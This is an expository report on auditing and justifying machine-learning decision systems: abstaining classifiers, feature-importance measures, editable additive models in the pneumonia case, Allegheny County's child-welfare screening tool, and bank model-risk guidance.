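IFAC, the system in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, comes closest to examining the reasons behind a prediction. It can withhold even a confident prediction if it finds signs of discrimination. Its designers first choose which features are sensitive, such as race and sex, and which group they believe is favoured, such as white men.

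IFAC then checks each prediction in two steps. The first compares the model's predictions across groups. For example, a model might predict a low income for 90 per cent of Black people with a master's degree but for only 40 per cent of other people with the same degree. If a person belongs to a group with a large enough gap, the second step compares them with the ten most similar people in the favoured group and the ten most similar outside it. IFAC treats the prediction as unfair if the share with a good recorded outcome is more than 30 percentage points higher among the ten from the favoured group than among the other ten.

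What happens next also depends on confidence, with separate thresholds for fair and unfair predictions.

| | High confidence | Low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction judged fair | Keep it | Abstain |
| Prediction judged unfair | Abstain | Reverse it |

The designers reverse predictions in the last cell because they expect predictions that are both unfair and uncertain to be wrong. This is bold, since nobody reviews those cases. IFAC also reverses some unfair predictions when it has used up its allowance for abstaining.

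In a test on US income data, the researchers set IFAC and an ordinary confidence threshold to each answer about 80 per cent of cases. A random forest that answered every case was right 78 per cent of the time. The confidence threshold raised accuracy to 83 per cent, and IFAC raised it to 80 per cent. But the confidence threshold also widened the gap between groups in how often the model wrongly predicted a low income. With the threshold, that error rate was 40 percentage points higher for Black women than for white men. With IFAC, the largest gap between groups was 20 points.

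Both methods raised accuracy from 62 to 65 per cent on criminal records from Wisconsin. IFAC narrowed the gaps between groups there too, but by less. The researchers think their test for unfairness was so strict that it flagged too few cases. A looser test made the error rates nearly equal.

IFAC also shows the reviewer why it abstained. The researchers describe two Black women in their thirties who worked in management. The model predicted low incomes for both, although most similar white men had high incomes. Many of those men had more education and worked longer hours than the first woman, so a reviewer might keep her prediction. The second woman matched them on both, so a reviewer might overturn hers. No reviewers took part in the experiments, so the example only illustrates how people could use the explanations.

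IFAC would miss the housing rule if the office listed only race and sex as sensitive, unless newcomers to a job were mostly of one race or sex. It could work well if the office added time in the current job to the list, with long-standing employees as the favoured group. IFAC would then find that the model refuses newcomers far more often. It would compare the man with similar claimants in older jobs, see that most of them had passed the check, and withhold his refusal despite the confidence of 0.97.

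Even a well-chosen list would not be enough for the healthcare algorithm. The second step relies on recorded outcomes, and comparing patients' costs would probably reveal nothing wrong, because the algorithm was unfair in using cost to represent need.

IFAC can therefore withhold some decisions that are arbitrary in the second sense, but only if its designers already suspect the feature involved and the labels are sound enough to reveal the difference. Before the benefits office could add time in the current job to its list, someone would have to discover that the model was counting it against people and ask why.

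## The case for auditing the features a model uses

A feature audit examines which features a model uses, how it uses them and on what grounds. Its advocates want it done before anyone relies on the model, because once the system is running, predictions based on a harmful rule look like any other confident predictions. If the benefits office had asked how its model uses time in the current job, and why, it might have learned about the missed appointments before refusing anyone.

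The work falls into six steps:

1. List every feature, with its source and the grounds for using it.
2. Measure how much the model relies on each feature.
3. Inspect the direction and shape of each feature's effect.
4. Ask people who know the field whether the effect would still hold once the institution acts on the predictions.
5. Test whether other features can stand in for a suspect one.
6. Edit the effect, constrain it, retrain the model or reject it.

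The first step of an audit needs no mathematics and can reveal problems. In the pneumonia records, Caruana and colleagues found that hospitals had recorded a heart rate of zero for 91 per cent of patients, because they entered zero when the rate was normal or hadn't been measured. They found the same coding for blood urea nitrogen, a test that can reveal kidney damage. The model predicted a lower risk for patients without a measurement, probably because doctors seldom order the test for people who look healthy. The feature therefore partly reflects the doctor's judgement, and its meaning would change if the hospital tested everyone.

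### Three ways to measure reliance

The most direct way to measure how much a model relies on a feature is to remove the feature, retrain the model and see how much accuracy falls. *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* (2020) calls this drop-column importance. It requires retraining the model once for each feature.

Permutation importance avoids the retraining. The auditor keeps the model, shuffles one feature's values among the cases and measures how much the error rises:

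importance of *j* = average of [loss(*y*, *f*(*x* with *j* shuffled)) − loss(*y*, *f*(*x*))].

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team and a single prediction is the winnings. Imagine that the features of a case become known one at a time. Each gets credit for the change in the expected prediction when its value arrives, and the Shapley value averages this credit over every possible order of arrival:

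*φ*(*j*) = Σ [|*S*|! (*d* − |*S*| − 1)! / *d*!] × [*v*(*S* with *j*) − *v*(*S*)].

In this formula, *d* is the number of features, *S* runs over all sets of features that exclude *j*, and *v*(*S*) is the expected prediction when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *j*.

The three methods can disagree when features are correlated. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the later check gives each housing claim a numerical mark, and that the model predicts it as

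predicted mark = *J* + 0.5*H*,

where *J* is months in the present job and *H* is household size. The data also include *P*, months in the employer's pension scheme, which the model ignores. All three features have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. *J* and *P* have a correlation of 0.9, since most people join the scheme soon after they start work, and *H* is unrelated to either.

| Measure | Job (*J*) | Pension (*P*) | Household (*H*) |
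|---|---|---|---|
| Removal and retraining | 0.19 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Permutation | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shapley, missing values from random claimants | 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Shapley, missing values from similar claimants | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

The first two rows are increases in average squared error and the last two are averages of squared Shapley values, so only comparisons within a row make sense. The figures follow from formulas in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) and, for permutation, *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019).

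Removing each feature and retraining the model ranks household size first, although its weight is only half that of the job, *J*. Without *J*, the retrained model gives *P* a weight of 0.9 and recovers most of the lost accuracy. Permutation ranks the job first by a wide margin because the model cannot adjust its weights after the values are shuffled.

The two Shapley rows differ in how they fill in features that have not yet been added. When the missing values come from similar claimants, and a claimant has *J* = 1, *P* = 1 and *H* = 0, adding *J* first raises the expected mark from 0 to 1, and *P* then adds nothing. Adding *P* first raises the expected mark to 0.9, and *J* then adds the remaining 0.1. Averaging the two orders gives *J* a credit of 0.55 and *P* a credit of 0.45, so *P* gets nearly half the credit even though the model ignores it.

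Filling the gaps with values from random claimants avoids this but, like shuffling, creates combinations that never occur. In Hooker and Mentch's example, shuffling pregnancy status among patients produces pregnant men, and a model's predictions for them are guesses. This is a problem for flexible models but not for linear ones. In their simulations, random forests and neural networks ranked two highly correlated features above three others with exactly the same true effect.

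Zhu and Apley propose a measure that moves a feature in small steps within the range of real cases and adds up the changes in the prediction. In the housing example it would give 1, 0 and 0.25, which matches the weights in the model. An auditor without this measure can use two of the older methods and treat disagreement between them as a sign of correlated features. A feature can score low under removal and retraining even if the model uses it.

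### Models that an expert can read and edit

An importance score doesn't show whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction, or whether its effect is strange for a few people. Generalized additive models with pairwise terms make this visible. They have the form

log-odds of the outcome = *β*₀ + Σ *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) + Σ *f*ᵢⱼ(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ).

The log-odds is the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the predicted probability. The constant *β*₀ is a baseline. Each *f*ᵢ is a curve that shows how much each value of a feature adds to or subtracts from the log-odds, and each *f*ᵢⱼ is a heat map that does the same for a pair of features. The baseline and these graphs make up the whole model.

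Hsiao, Kumar and Rathje (2026) explain in *Domain-informed explainable boosting machines for trustworthy lateral spread predictions* how a common version learns the curves. The algorithm takes the features in turn and, for each one, adds a tiny decision tree that corrects a little of the remaining error. It can repeat this cycle up to 5,000 times. Each feature's curve is the sum of its trees. The algorithm then adds pairwise terms to capture what the single curves missed.

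The pneumonia model had 46 single-feature terms and 10 pairwise terms. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression, so using a readable model did not reduce accuracy on these records.

To see how an edit works, suppose a patient starts from a baseline of −2.2, or a 10 per cent risk of death. Being 86 years old adds 0.35 and a very high fever adds 1, so the total is −0.85, or a risk of 30 per cent. If a history of asthma subtracts 0.2, the predicted risk falls to 26 per cent. An expert can set the asthma term to zero, which restores the 30 per cent, or redraw it as +0.2, which gives 34 per cent. Neither edit requires retraining. Caruana and colleagues also shift every graph so that it averages zero over the training patients, so deleting a term does not push predictions up or down overall.

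*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) presents GAM Changer, a tool for such edits. The expert can select part of a curve and flatten it, replace it with a straight line, make it rise or fall throughout, or delete its effect. The tool recalculates accuracy for everyone, for the people affected and for any chosen subgroup. It also logs each edit so that someone else can review or undo it.

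The team and a physician used the tool to edit the pneumonia model. They began with the age curve, in which patients over 100 had about the same predicted risk as people 30 years younger. Raising their risk to that of slightly younger patients lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. In the sample on screen, the edit affected 28 patients and caused the model to misclassify two who had survived. The tool also showed that the affected patients were disproportionately women, since women live longer. The team then deleted the asthma effect.

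### Other suspicious terms in the pneumonia records

*The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) measured the asthma effect and the similar effects of chest pain and chronic lung disease, after adjusting for the other recorded risk factors. Patients with a history of chest pain had more than 30 per cent lower odds of death, an effect that the researchers of the 1990s had missed. The odds were 20 per cent lower with asthma and 18 per cent lower with chronic lung disease. The results did not depend on the type of model, and the likely explanation is the same for all three effects.

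The curve for creatinine, a substance that builds up in the blood when the kidneys fail, was also suspicious. Levels above 5 mg/dL indicate advanced kidney failure, but patients above that level were less likely to die than the model's curve for lower levels would suggest. Lengerich and colleagues devised two automatic tests for shapes like this. One detects sudden jumps by checking whether a curve with a jump fits the data better than a locally straight one. The other detects changes in a curve's direction. A jump at a round number often means that doctors start a treatment at that level.

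Such tests would help an auditor who has a hundred curves to review, but they would not have found the asthma effect, because a yes-or-no feature has no curve to check for jumps or bends. Finding that effect still requires someone who knows that asthma is dangerous.

### Asking whether the effect would survive the decision

An expert asked only whether the asthma effect is real should say yes, because it appears in the records. It is more useful to ask whether asthmatics would still do well if the hospital sent home patients rated low-risk.

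*Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022) shows how a hospital can organise the inspection. The model predicted which patients would return to intensive care within three days of leaving it. A senior physician from the wards, a senior physician responsible for the data and the model's developer agreed in advance on a list of what would count as a problem. For each graph, they then settled what it showed, checked it against the list and decided whether to remove it.

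The researchers started with 1,423 features, too many for anyone to inspect, so they first had an algorithm choose at most 80 single-feature curves and 20 feature pairs. The final model used 67 features. Its AUC was 0.680, against 0.665 for a standard black-box method, so even after the inspection it was no less accurate than the alternative, though neither model was very good.

The choice of expert matters as much as the procedure. A statistician at the benefits office would see that people in new jobs fail the check more often, but an inspector might know that this is because they are at work when inspectors call. An expert who looked only at the curves of the healthcare cost algorithm might approve them all, because high past costs do predict high future costs.

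### Testing for stand-ins

Suppose the office decides that its model should not count time in the current job against anyone. Deleting that column may change little if other features, known as proxies, carry the same information.

One test is to train a second model to predict the suspect feature from all the others. In the worked example, pension months alone account for 81 per cent of the variation in time in the job (the square of their correlation). Because the second model can combine features, it can also find several weak stand-ins that together predict the suspect feature well.

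Another test is to retrain the model without the suspect feature and see how the other weights change. In the example, the weight on pension months rises from 0 to 0.9. A claimant two units below average on both features used to lose 2 points for the new job and now loses 1.8, nine-tenths of the original penalty, for the short pension record.

Both tests require the office to have data on the suspect feature, which can be awkward if the feature is race. They also don't show whether a stand-in has a legitimate use of its own. For instance, income is related to time in a job, but the office needs income data to work out who is entitled to support.

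### Remove the feature or edit its effect?

Caruana (2017) argues in *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling* that deleting a suspect feature before training, as many developers would, hides the problem and makes it harder to correct, because the feature's influence moves into the features that correlate with it. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana recommends letting the model become "as biased as it can be" and deleting or editing terms once the developer has seen what it learned.

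The worked example supports this advice. If the office trains with *J* and then sets its term to zero, the prediction becomes 0.5*H*, and a new job no longer counts against anyone, directly or through the pension record. If it deletes *J* before training, the prediction becomes 0.9*P* + 0.5*H*. The pneumonia records have the same problem, since wheezing and chronic lung disease could take over part of the asthma effect.

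Editing can also make abstention work better. The man who started work three weeks ago had a score of 0.03. Suppose his short time in the job lowered it by 3 points on the log-odds scale. Setting that term to zero would raise his score to 0.38 and lower the model's confidence in a refusal to 0.62, so the system would send his claim to a caseworker.

Deleting a feature still has advantages. An outsider can easily verify the deletion, and the law may forbid a lender from using age or race at all. Of the seven data scientists whom Wang, Kale and colleagues interviewed, one dropped features whose curves made no sense to the experts, and another worked at a firm where a legal compliance team decided which features a model could include. A third thought retraining until the model learned the expected pattern was more objective than changing a curve by hand.

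Caruana's method also depends on the model having assigned the effect to the right feature. If training had split the effect evenly between *J* and *P*, setting *J* to zero would leave half of it in *P*. This could happen, because *Nonparametric Feature Impact and Importance* notes that correlated features tend to share importance in random forests, and Caruana concedes that additive models do not cure correlation. The expert may therefore have to edit several curves. Keeping the feature still seems better where the law allows it, because its stand-ins are much easier to find while it is there for comparison. If the model is too opaque to edit confidently, the office can reject it, as the pneumonia researchers rejected their neural networks.

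### Which features people consider fair

A feature can have a real and well-understood effect and still be an unfair basis for a decision. Grgić-Hlača, Redmiles and colleagues (2018), in *Human Perceptions of Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, asked 576 people about features used to predict reoffending. They identified eight considerations behind the answers:

- whether the institution can assess the feature reliably;
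- whether it is relevant to the decision;
- whether it is private;
- whether the person chose it;
- whether it causes the outcome;
- whether using it could create a vicious cycle;
- whether using it would widen gaps between groups;
- whether it results from membership of a sensitive group, such as a race.

The researchers could use a person's views on these eight points to predict, with more than 85 per cent accuracy, whether that person would call the feature fair. But people disagreed considerably about many features, so an office will not always get a clear answer from a survey.

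A companion paper, *Beyond Distributive Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2018), asked people whether a feature would be fair to use if it made predictions more accurate, and whether it would be fair if it widened the gaps between groups. Restricting a model to features that people approved of made it somewhat less accurate but did little harm to the fairness of its outcomes.

These surveys are most useful in the first step of an audit, when someone has to justify using each feature. They are a poor guide to harmful effects. Few people would object to a hospital considering a patient's asthma, for example, but the pneumonia model used that feature wrongly.

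### Manipulated explanations

An institution can deliberately mislead an auditor. LIME and SHAP, two popular tools for explaining individual predictions, test a model on artificial cases. A dishonest developer can build a model that detects these cases and does not discriminate on them, while still discriminating against real people.

*Rule of Thumb* (2026) recreated such models for credit scoring and criminal justice. Each relied on a sensitive feature and used a harmless one as a decoy. In nine of the ten experiments, LIME and SHAP ranked the sensitive feature first no more than 5 per cent of the time. In the tenth, they still ranked the decoy first more often than the sensitive feature. The paper proposes a different explanation method intended to resist the trick.

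An explanation can mislead an auditor even when nobody has rigged the model. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept the model the same and changed only how the explanation described its features. For one person in US income data, age was the most important feature when recorded in years but only the fifth most important when grouped into ranges. In some cases its rank moved by as many as 20 places. Merging racial categories could bring the apparent importance of race close to zero. Analysts often group ages and categories for innocent reasons, so an auditor would have trouble proving intent to mislead. Hwang and colleagues call for guidelines on these choices.

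Additive models are harder to disguise in this way, because the graphs are the model and not an approximation of it. An auditor has to confirm that the institution runs the model it handed over and that the features are labeled accurately.

### Importance is not causation

Even an accurate importance score only measures how much a model relies on a feature, not what the feature does in the world. Zhu and Apley illustrate this with scurvy. Sailors who ate citrus fruit did not get the disease, so citrus would have a high importance score in a model trained on their diets. But boiled citrus juice did not protect sailors, so supplying it on the basis of that score would have failed. Boiling destroys vitamin C, which was not in the model's data.

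This objection is correct and is the reason for the fourth step of the audit. Other data can sometimes help the expert to answer. Lengerich and colleagues found that in intensive care records the risk of death fell once sodium in the blood rose above 150 mEq/L, although such levels are dangerous. They then found in the treatment records that doctors gave more water and electrolytes at those levels. This gives the auditor a specific explanation to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the treatment lowered the risk. An office could similarly compare failed housing checks with the inspectors' appointment times.

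### When the expert is wrong

An expert may wrongly correct a true effect. Hsiao and colleagues studied ground that slid sideways in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. Their model had learned that very shallow groundwater made sliding less likely, which contradicts the physics. Only 21 training sites had such shallow water, and only 2 of those had slid. The researchers redrew the model's curve for this effect and others, which reduced accuracy by 4 to 5 per cent.

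They suspect that something missing from the data, such as soil type, had kept the other 19 sites in place. If so, the learned curve misrepresented the physics but predicted those sites correctly, and adding that variable to the data would be better than redrawing the curve. The pneumonia records reflect the treatment that patients received, so an edited model may fit them less accurately and still be safer for deciding admissions. Predictions do not affect an earthquake, however, so the lost accuracy at Christchurch is harder to justify.

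Experts also disagree with one another. Wang, Kale and colleagues showed the seven data scientists in their study a loan model that gave slightly lower scores to applicants with almost no debt. Five thought this made sense because such people may have little experience with loans. Two of those five raised the scores anyway, one because they believed a model should not penalise people for having no debt. The edit log should record that reason as a judgement about fairness. Another participant worried that anyone with access could "add whatever relationship they want".

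A partial safeguard is to measure how much accuracy is lost through the edits. *Value-oriented policy distillation for interpretable wind farm power control* (2026) recommends first training the most accurate additive model, then pruning or extending it on expert advice. The developer can compare the two versions and ask the expert to justify any large loss.

### Models without a list of features

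A large language model reads a housing claim as text, with no separate column for time in the job. Its output might depend on a start date, a remark about a new employer or the claimant's style of writing. Auditors therefore can't list the model's features, the first step of the audit, in the usual way.

*IDEA* (2026) makes a language model work through named factors with numerical weights, which an expert can inspect and change. Three experts ranked the factors without seeing the weights, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.83 with the system's. The experts then examined 100 wrong decisions and removed factors that seemed irrelevant or added missing ones, which corrected 38 of the decisions. Giving equivalent advice in words to a language model that reasoned step by step corrected only 12. The test covered only wrong decisions, so it does not show how many correct ones the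 same edits would have made wrong.

Researchers have also tried to edit language models by changing their weights so that they give a different answer to a particular question. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested such edits by turning the new answer into a statement and asking the edited model whether it was true. Accuracy was far below the success rate measured the usual way. A model could complete a sentence with the new answer and then fail to confirm that the answer was true, so an office that edited out a harmful rule this way could find that the model still applied the rule to claims worded differently.

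## The case for justifying the target and the decision, or not automating

A model can pass a feature audit and still harm people because its target is wrong. Suppose the benefits office has removed the effect of short job tenure from its model. The model still uses household size, and nobody objects, because the amount of housing support depends on it. But the office still records a missed inspection as an invalid claim. People who live alone have nobody else to open the door, so they miss more inspections, and the model lowers their scores. An expert who saw the curve for household size might well approve it, since some claimants do hide a partner to claim as single. The office would do better to stop counting missed inspections as evidence against a claim than to keep correcting features one at a time.

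A sound target does not determine what to do with a prediction, either. If the office predicts that a claim will probably fail because a payslip is missing, it can respond to that same prediction by refusing the claim or by asking for the payslip.

Some critics therefore want a model justification, in which the institution explains why the target, the features and the resulting action serve a legitimate goal, and tests that explanation. If it cannot justify them, it should not automate the decision.

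*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston, Kawakami and colleagues, 2022) calls a model valid if it predicts what its designers think it predicts. It treats validity as a precondition for fairness, because equal error rates mean little if the auditor counts errors against the wrong outcome. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) finds the opposite priority in hiring, where vendors advertise that their tools have passed bias audits but none, to Narayanan's knowledge, has allowed an independent audit of whether its tool works. One video-interview tool gave a candidate a much higher score when testers digitally added a bookshelf to the background.

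### Five questions to ask before automating

Coston and colleagues dislike checklists of steps to complete before release, because these assume that release will follow. They would start by asking whether a model is appropriate at all. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, add that someone must also be entitled to make the decision, however accurate the system is. Together with the work on intervention and appeal described below, these proposals suggest five questions:

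1. What should the decision achieve, and who has the authority to settle that?
2. What would the institution ask an oracle, and how does the recorded target differ from that?
3. Do the records represent the people about whom the institution will decide?
4. Does acting on the prediction leave people better off than the alternatives would?
5. Can the people affected see the grounds for a decision, challenge it and get it corrected?

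The target should be justified before the decision. A family can appeal against a wrong entry in its file, for example, but correcting the entry will do little good if the model predicts the wrong thing.

### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of suspected child neglect the county should investigate. They make more than 80 screening decisions a day, according to the county's human services department (Allegheny County DHS, 2024). Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a risk score, which they can override. The county adopted the tool after community engagement, validation, an ethical review and an independent evaluation, according to the county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* page.

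Staff want to protect children from both immediate danger and long-term neglect. Coston and colleagues warn that a model built around one of these aims may do worse than expected on the two together, so somebody has to weigh them against each other. Narayanan adds that developers may choose whatever is technically convenient if officials leave this decision to them, although nobody has authorised them to make public policy.

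**The target.** A hotline worker would ideally know whether the child will suffer harm or neglect in the next year, but the records show only whether someone reported the family again and whether the agency removed the child. A neighbour can report a family in which nothing is wrong, and a child's suffering can go unreported. Poor families and families of colour are also more likely to face a repeat report than other families at the same true level of risk. Removal is the agency's own decision, so a model that predicts removal is partly predicting what the agency will do.

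The tool's developers respond with their finding that children with higher removal scores also had a higher risk of hospital treatment for injuries, an outcome the agency does not control. This is evidence that the score is related to harm, but injuries are an imperfect check. The tool is meant to identify neglect, such as inadequate housing or poor hygiene, while Pennsylvania handles physical and sexual abuse separately, according to NCJA, a US criminal justice association.

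The county has much more complete data on families who use public services than on those who pay for private care. Wang and colleagues warn that the model could therefore predict poverty instead of maltreatment. An audit of the same records may not reveal this. Coston and colleagues cite a study of police stops in New York in which error rates were equal across groups among the people stopped but unequal among all city residents.

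An investigation can change what happens to a child, for instance by getting the parents help. A model that learns from past outcomes without allowing for this will give low scores to families whom investigation helped, and staff may then screen out similar families. The pneumonia models had the same flaw with asthma. Coston and colleagues propose predicting what will happen if the agency takes no further action. Even then, one family may have a high score because of poverty and another because of abuse, and the first may need money more than an investigation.

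A trial can test whether the scores help. *Better Together?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly chose the households for which child-protection workers would see scores. Each household stayed in its group even if someone reported it again, which lets researchers compare children's outcomes with and without the tool. An earlier trial had assigned scores by day and team, so families with repeated reports were more likely to end up in the group with scores.

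Liu and colleagues argue that institutions should evaluate every such model as a change of policy, because accurate predictions can lead to very different results. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, advising based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. A study of Wisconsin's dropout warning system suggested that it had little or no effect. In a pilot that recommended programmes for jobseekers, caseworkers largely ignored the recommendations.

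Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026) report in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* that the Allegheny tool reduced the gaps between Black and White children in screening decisions and removals. Their analysis of error rates suggests that both groups also benefited. Two of the three authors helped develop the tool, and any error rate depends on which outcome researchers use to count errors. An earlier study, cited by Wang and colleagues, found that the tool's recommendations were more racially unequal than the decisions before it. Both findings can be true because staff do not always follow the score.

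**The right to challenge.** A glitch once produced wrong scores in Allegheny County, but the families under investigation did not know about it and so could not correct it. Larimer County in Colorado planned to share scores with families if it adopted a similar tool, while Oregon kept its scores from them, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*. A lawsuit is a slow and expensive way to question a score. In 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss a disabled couple's lawsuit over the removal of their child in the Pittsburgh area, according to the advocacy group NCCPR (2026). The group expects the case to examine the tool too, although only people are defendants.

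The county therefore has some evidence that its tool improved on earlier practice, but its case is weaker on whether removal is the right target and whether families can challenge a score.

### Illegitimate by default

Wang and colleagues would require developers to answer such questions before anyone uses their systems. In predictive optimization, as they define it, an institution bases a decision about a person on a machine learning prediction of a future outcome for that person. A college that admits applicants by their predicted first-year grades fits the definition. A college that uses a fixed test score does not, because it uses no machine learning. A college that trains a model to imitate its admissions officers also falls outside the definition, because the model predicts a judgement instead of a future event.

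The researchers reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages, including search results from the *New York Times*, research papers and descriptions of machine learning contests. They found 47 possible examples and selected eight that were consequential, still in use and well enough documented to study. The eight were COMPAS, the Allegheny tool, ImpactPro and Upstart, along with HireVue for hiring, Navigate for student dropout, Facebook's suicide prediction and Velogica for life insurance.

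Developers commonly promise that such systems are accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues argue that the public accepted the systems because of these promises, so the systems are legitimate only if developers keep the promises. They identify seven flaws that undermine the promises. The last column of the table below applies their argument to abstention.

| Flaw | Example | Can abstention help? |
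|---|---|---|
| A good prediction may lead to a bad decision | High bail, set because of predicted reoffending, can make reoffending more likely | No |
| The target differs from the goal | Re-arrest stands in for crime | No |
| The training data differ from the cases in use | Some places using a pretrial tool had less than a tenth of the violent reoffending in its training data | Partly, if the new cases look unfamiliar |
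| Social outcomes are hard to predict | COMPAS was no more accurate than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice | Yes, but it may have to abstain very often |
| Performance differs between groups | COMPAS had nearly twice the false positive rate for Black defendants as for White defendants | Sometimes, but it can also widen the gap |
| People cannot contest decisions | The Dutch welfare system wrongly accused 30,000 parents of fraud | Partly, for cases that reach a person |
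| People change their behaviour to suit the system | Defendants can give COMPAS's questionnaire the answers that look safest | No |

Abstention helps most when the outcome is hard to predict. If a model can do little better than guess about most defendants, a strict threshold will send most of them to a judge, and the court will automate very little. Changes in the data are harder to detect, because a defendant in a low-crime county may look just like those in the training data. The model can then be confident and badly wrong about the local risk. The model's confidence also doesn't show whether a defendant has learned which answers to give.

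Wang and colleagues found no system among those they studied in which prediction alone could settle the decision. Some researchers think many decisions are of this kind, and their standard example is whether to carry an umbrella, which depends on the forecast but doesn't affect the rain. Wang and colleagues also examined a proposal to use predicted deaths to decide who should get a new hip or knee. Replacing the riskiest 10 per cent of patients with lower-risk ones would avoid 10,512 operations on people who would die within a year. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would survive, almost four for every operation avoided. Wang and colleagues concede that their objection would be weaker if the policy affected only the riskiest 1 per cent. A higher threshold can reduce the number of mistaken refusals, but it still wouldn't identify the patients who would benefit most from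 surgery.

Wang and colleagues report evidence of every flaw in every system, 56 findings in all. But 34 of these, including all seven for Velogica, rest on partial or circumstantial evidence, which the researchers blame partly on developers' secrecy. Their argument about the whole category depends less on the count than on the claim that the flaws come from steps every such system shares, such as choosing a target and training on past cases. That claim is persuasive for targets and interventions but less so for accuracy, which varies with the task.

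"Against Predictive Optimization" concludes that predictive optimization is presumptively illegitimate. It is up to the developer or the institution to overturn that presumption, so campaigners don't have to prove harm in one system after another. The paper provides 27 questions for doing this, two to five on each flaw. It would require more justification from public bodies, for systems that people cannot avoid, and for decisions that impose severe burdens. An advertiser predicting who wants a holiday has much less to justify than a court using predictions to decide whom to detain.

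Stone and Mittelstadt object that accuracy, fairness and efficiency are the wrong test of legitimacy, since even a system with all three could give power to someone with no right to it. When a court adopts COMPAS, for example, a private company gains influence over who goes to jail. Wang and colleagues share that concern and present the three promises only as minimum conditions for legitimacy.

### How banks validate their models

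Banks already have a working practice of model justification. On 17 April 2026 three US banking agencies replaced guidance that dated from 2011, as the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. Under the new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, development generally begins with a clear statement of what the model is for. Validation normally takes place before first use and has three parts:

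- **Conceptual soundness:** reviewers examine the design, the assumptions and the choice of data, along with the evidence for them.
- **Outcomes analysis:** they compare the model's outputs with what actually happened.
- **Ongoing monitoring:** they check whether the model still performs as expected when products, customers or markets change.

The agencies also expect "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with the knowledge to find faults, the independence to report them, and the influence to get them fixed. In the benefits office, such an expert could stop the launch after asking why a missed appointment proves a claim invalid. A bank should validate models it buys from vendors, and consider further analysis before it uses a model for a new purpose. The agencies warn that even a sound and accurate model can be risky if a bank misuses it, a danger that the pneumonia models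 also posed.

However, the agencies define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, so a lender could validate a credit model thoroughly without asking how a refusal affects the applicant. Their definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it, so a scheme like Robodebt would probably escape review. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents, though the agencies say banks should still decide on suitable controls for them.

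Banks show that independent challenge is practical, but their supervisors no longer insist on it. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow the guidance, though they can still act if poor model management breaks the law or makes a bank unsafe. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with assets above $30 billion. The law firm Davis Polk notes that examiners had long treated the 2011 version as if it had the force of law. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

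### The case for explicit prediction

An agency that refuses to use a model still has to decide whom to help. Johnson and Zhang argue in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?* (2022) that critics often compare algorithms with the wrong alternative. US social agencies seldom leave caseworkers free to choose who gets scarce help. Officials instead pick a few attributes, sort people into categories such as "low income", and decide which categories come first.

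These rules often fail to serve their purpose. Johnson and Zhang (2019), in *Manual Categories Versus Machine Learning in U.S. Social Policy*, report that housing authorities tend to rank veterans above households that spend more than 30 per cent of their income on rent, although helping the second group seems closer to the purpose of housing aid. People can see which groups have priority but not why. An agency that used a model would have to specify an outcome to predict, such as homelessness. It might then help people the political process neglects, such as those with substance dependence.

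Hand-made categories also require proof, and eligible people miss out if they lack the time or knowledge to supply it. Johnson and Zhang suggest that a model could instead use records the government already holds. This could spare people a lot of paperwork, but South Africa's distress grant shows the risk of relying on outdated records.

Naming a target makes a decision more open only if the public can see and debate the choice. Narayanan points out that officials usually discover their priorities by comparing actual policies, so they may struggle to state a goal in advance. In organ allocation, algorithms have given more weight to the total benefit from transplants and less to other moral considerations, apparently with little public debate.

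The strongest quantitative evidence for prediction comes from bail decisions. In one simulation that Narayanan cites, an algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Narayanan replies that this doesn't settle how much risk justifies detention. Another study asked people to choose between being the victim of a crime and spending time in jail. Their answers implied that even a short detention does so much harm that no existing tool can identify people dangerous enough to justify it. This is a serious objection to detaining people based on a score, but it applies at least as strongly to detaining them based on a judge's hunch. With an explicit score, people can at least see the threshold and dispute it.

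Results from real reforms are harder to interpret than results from simulations. New Jersey began using risk assessments in place of much judicial discretion in 2017, and pretrial detention has since fallen by 67 per cent. Liu and colleagues caution that wider reforms often accompany such tools, which makes the tools' own effect hard to isolate.

Human judgement also has limits. Erin Dalton, the director of Allegheny County's human services department, defended its tool by saying that workers should not have to make some 15,000 such decisions a year with very imperfect information. Wang and colleagues accept that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would leave the flaws in place or cause other serious harm.

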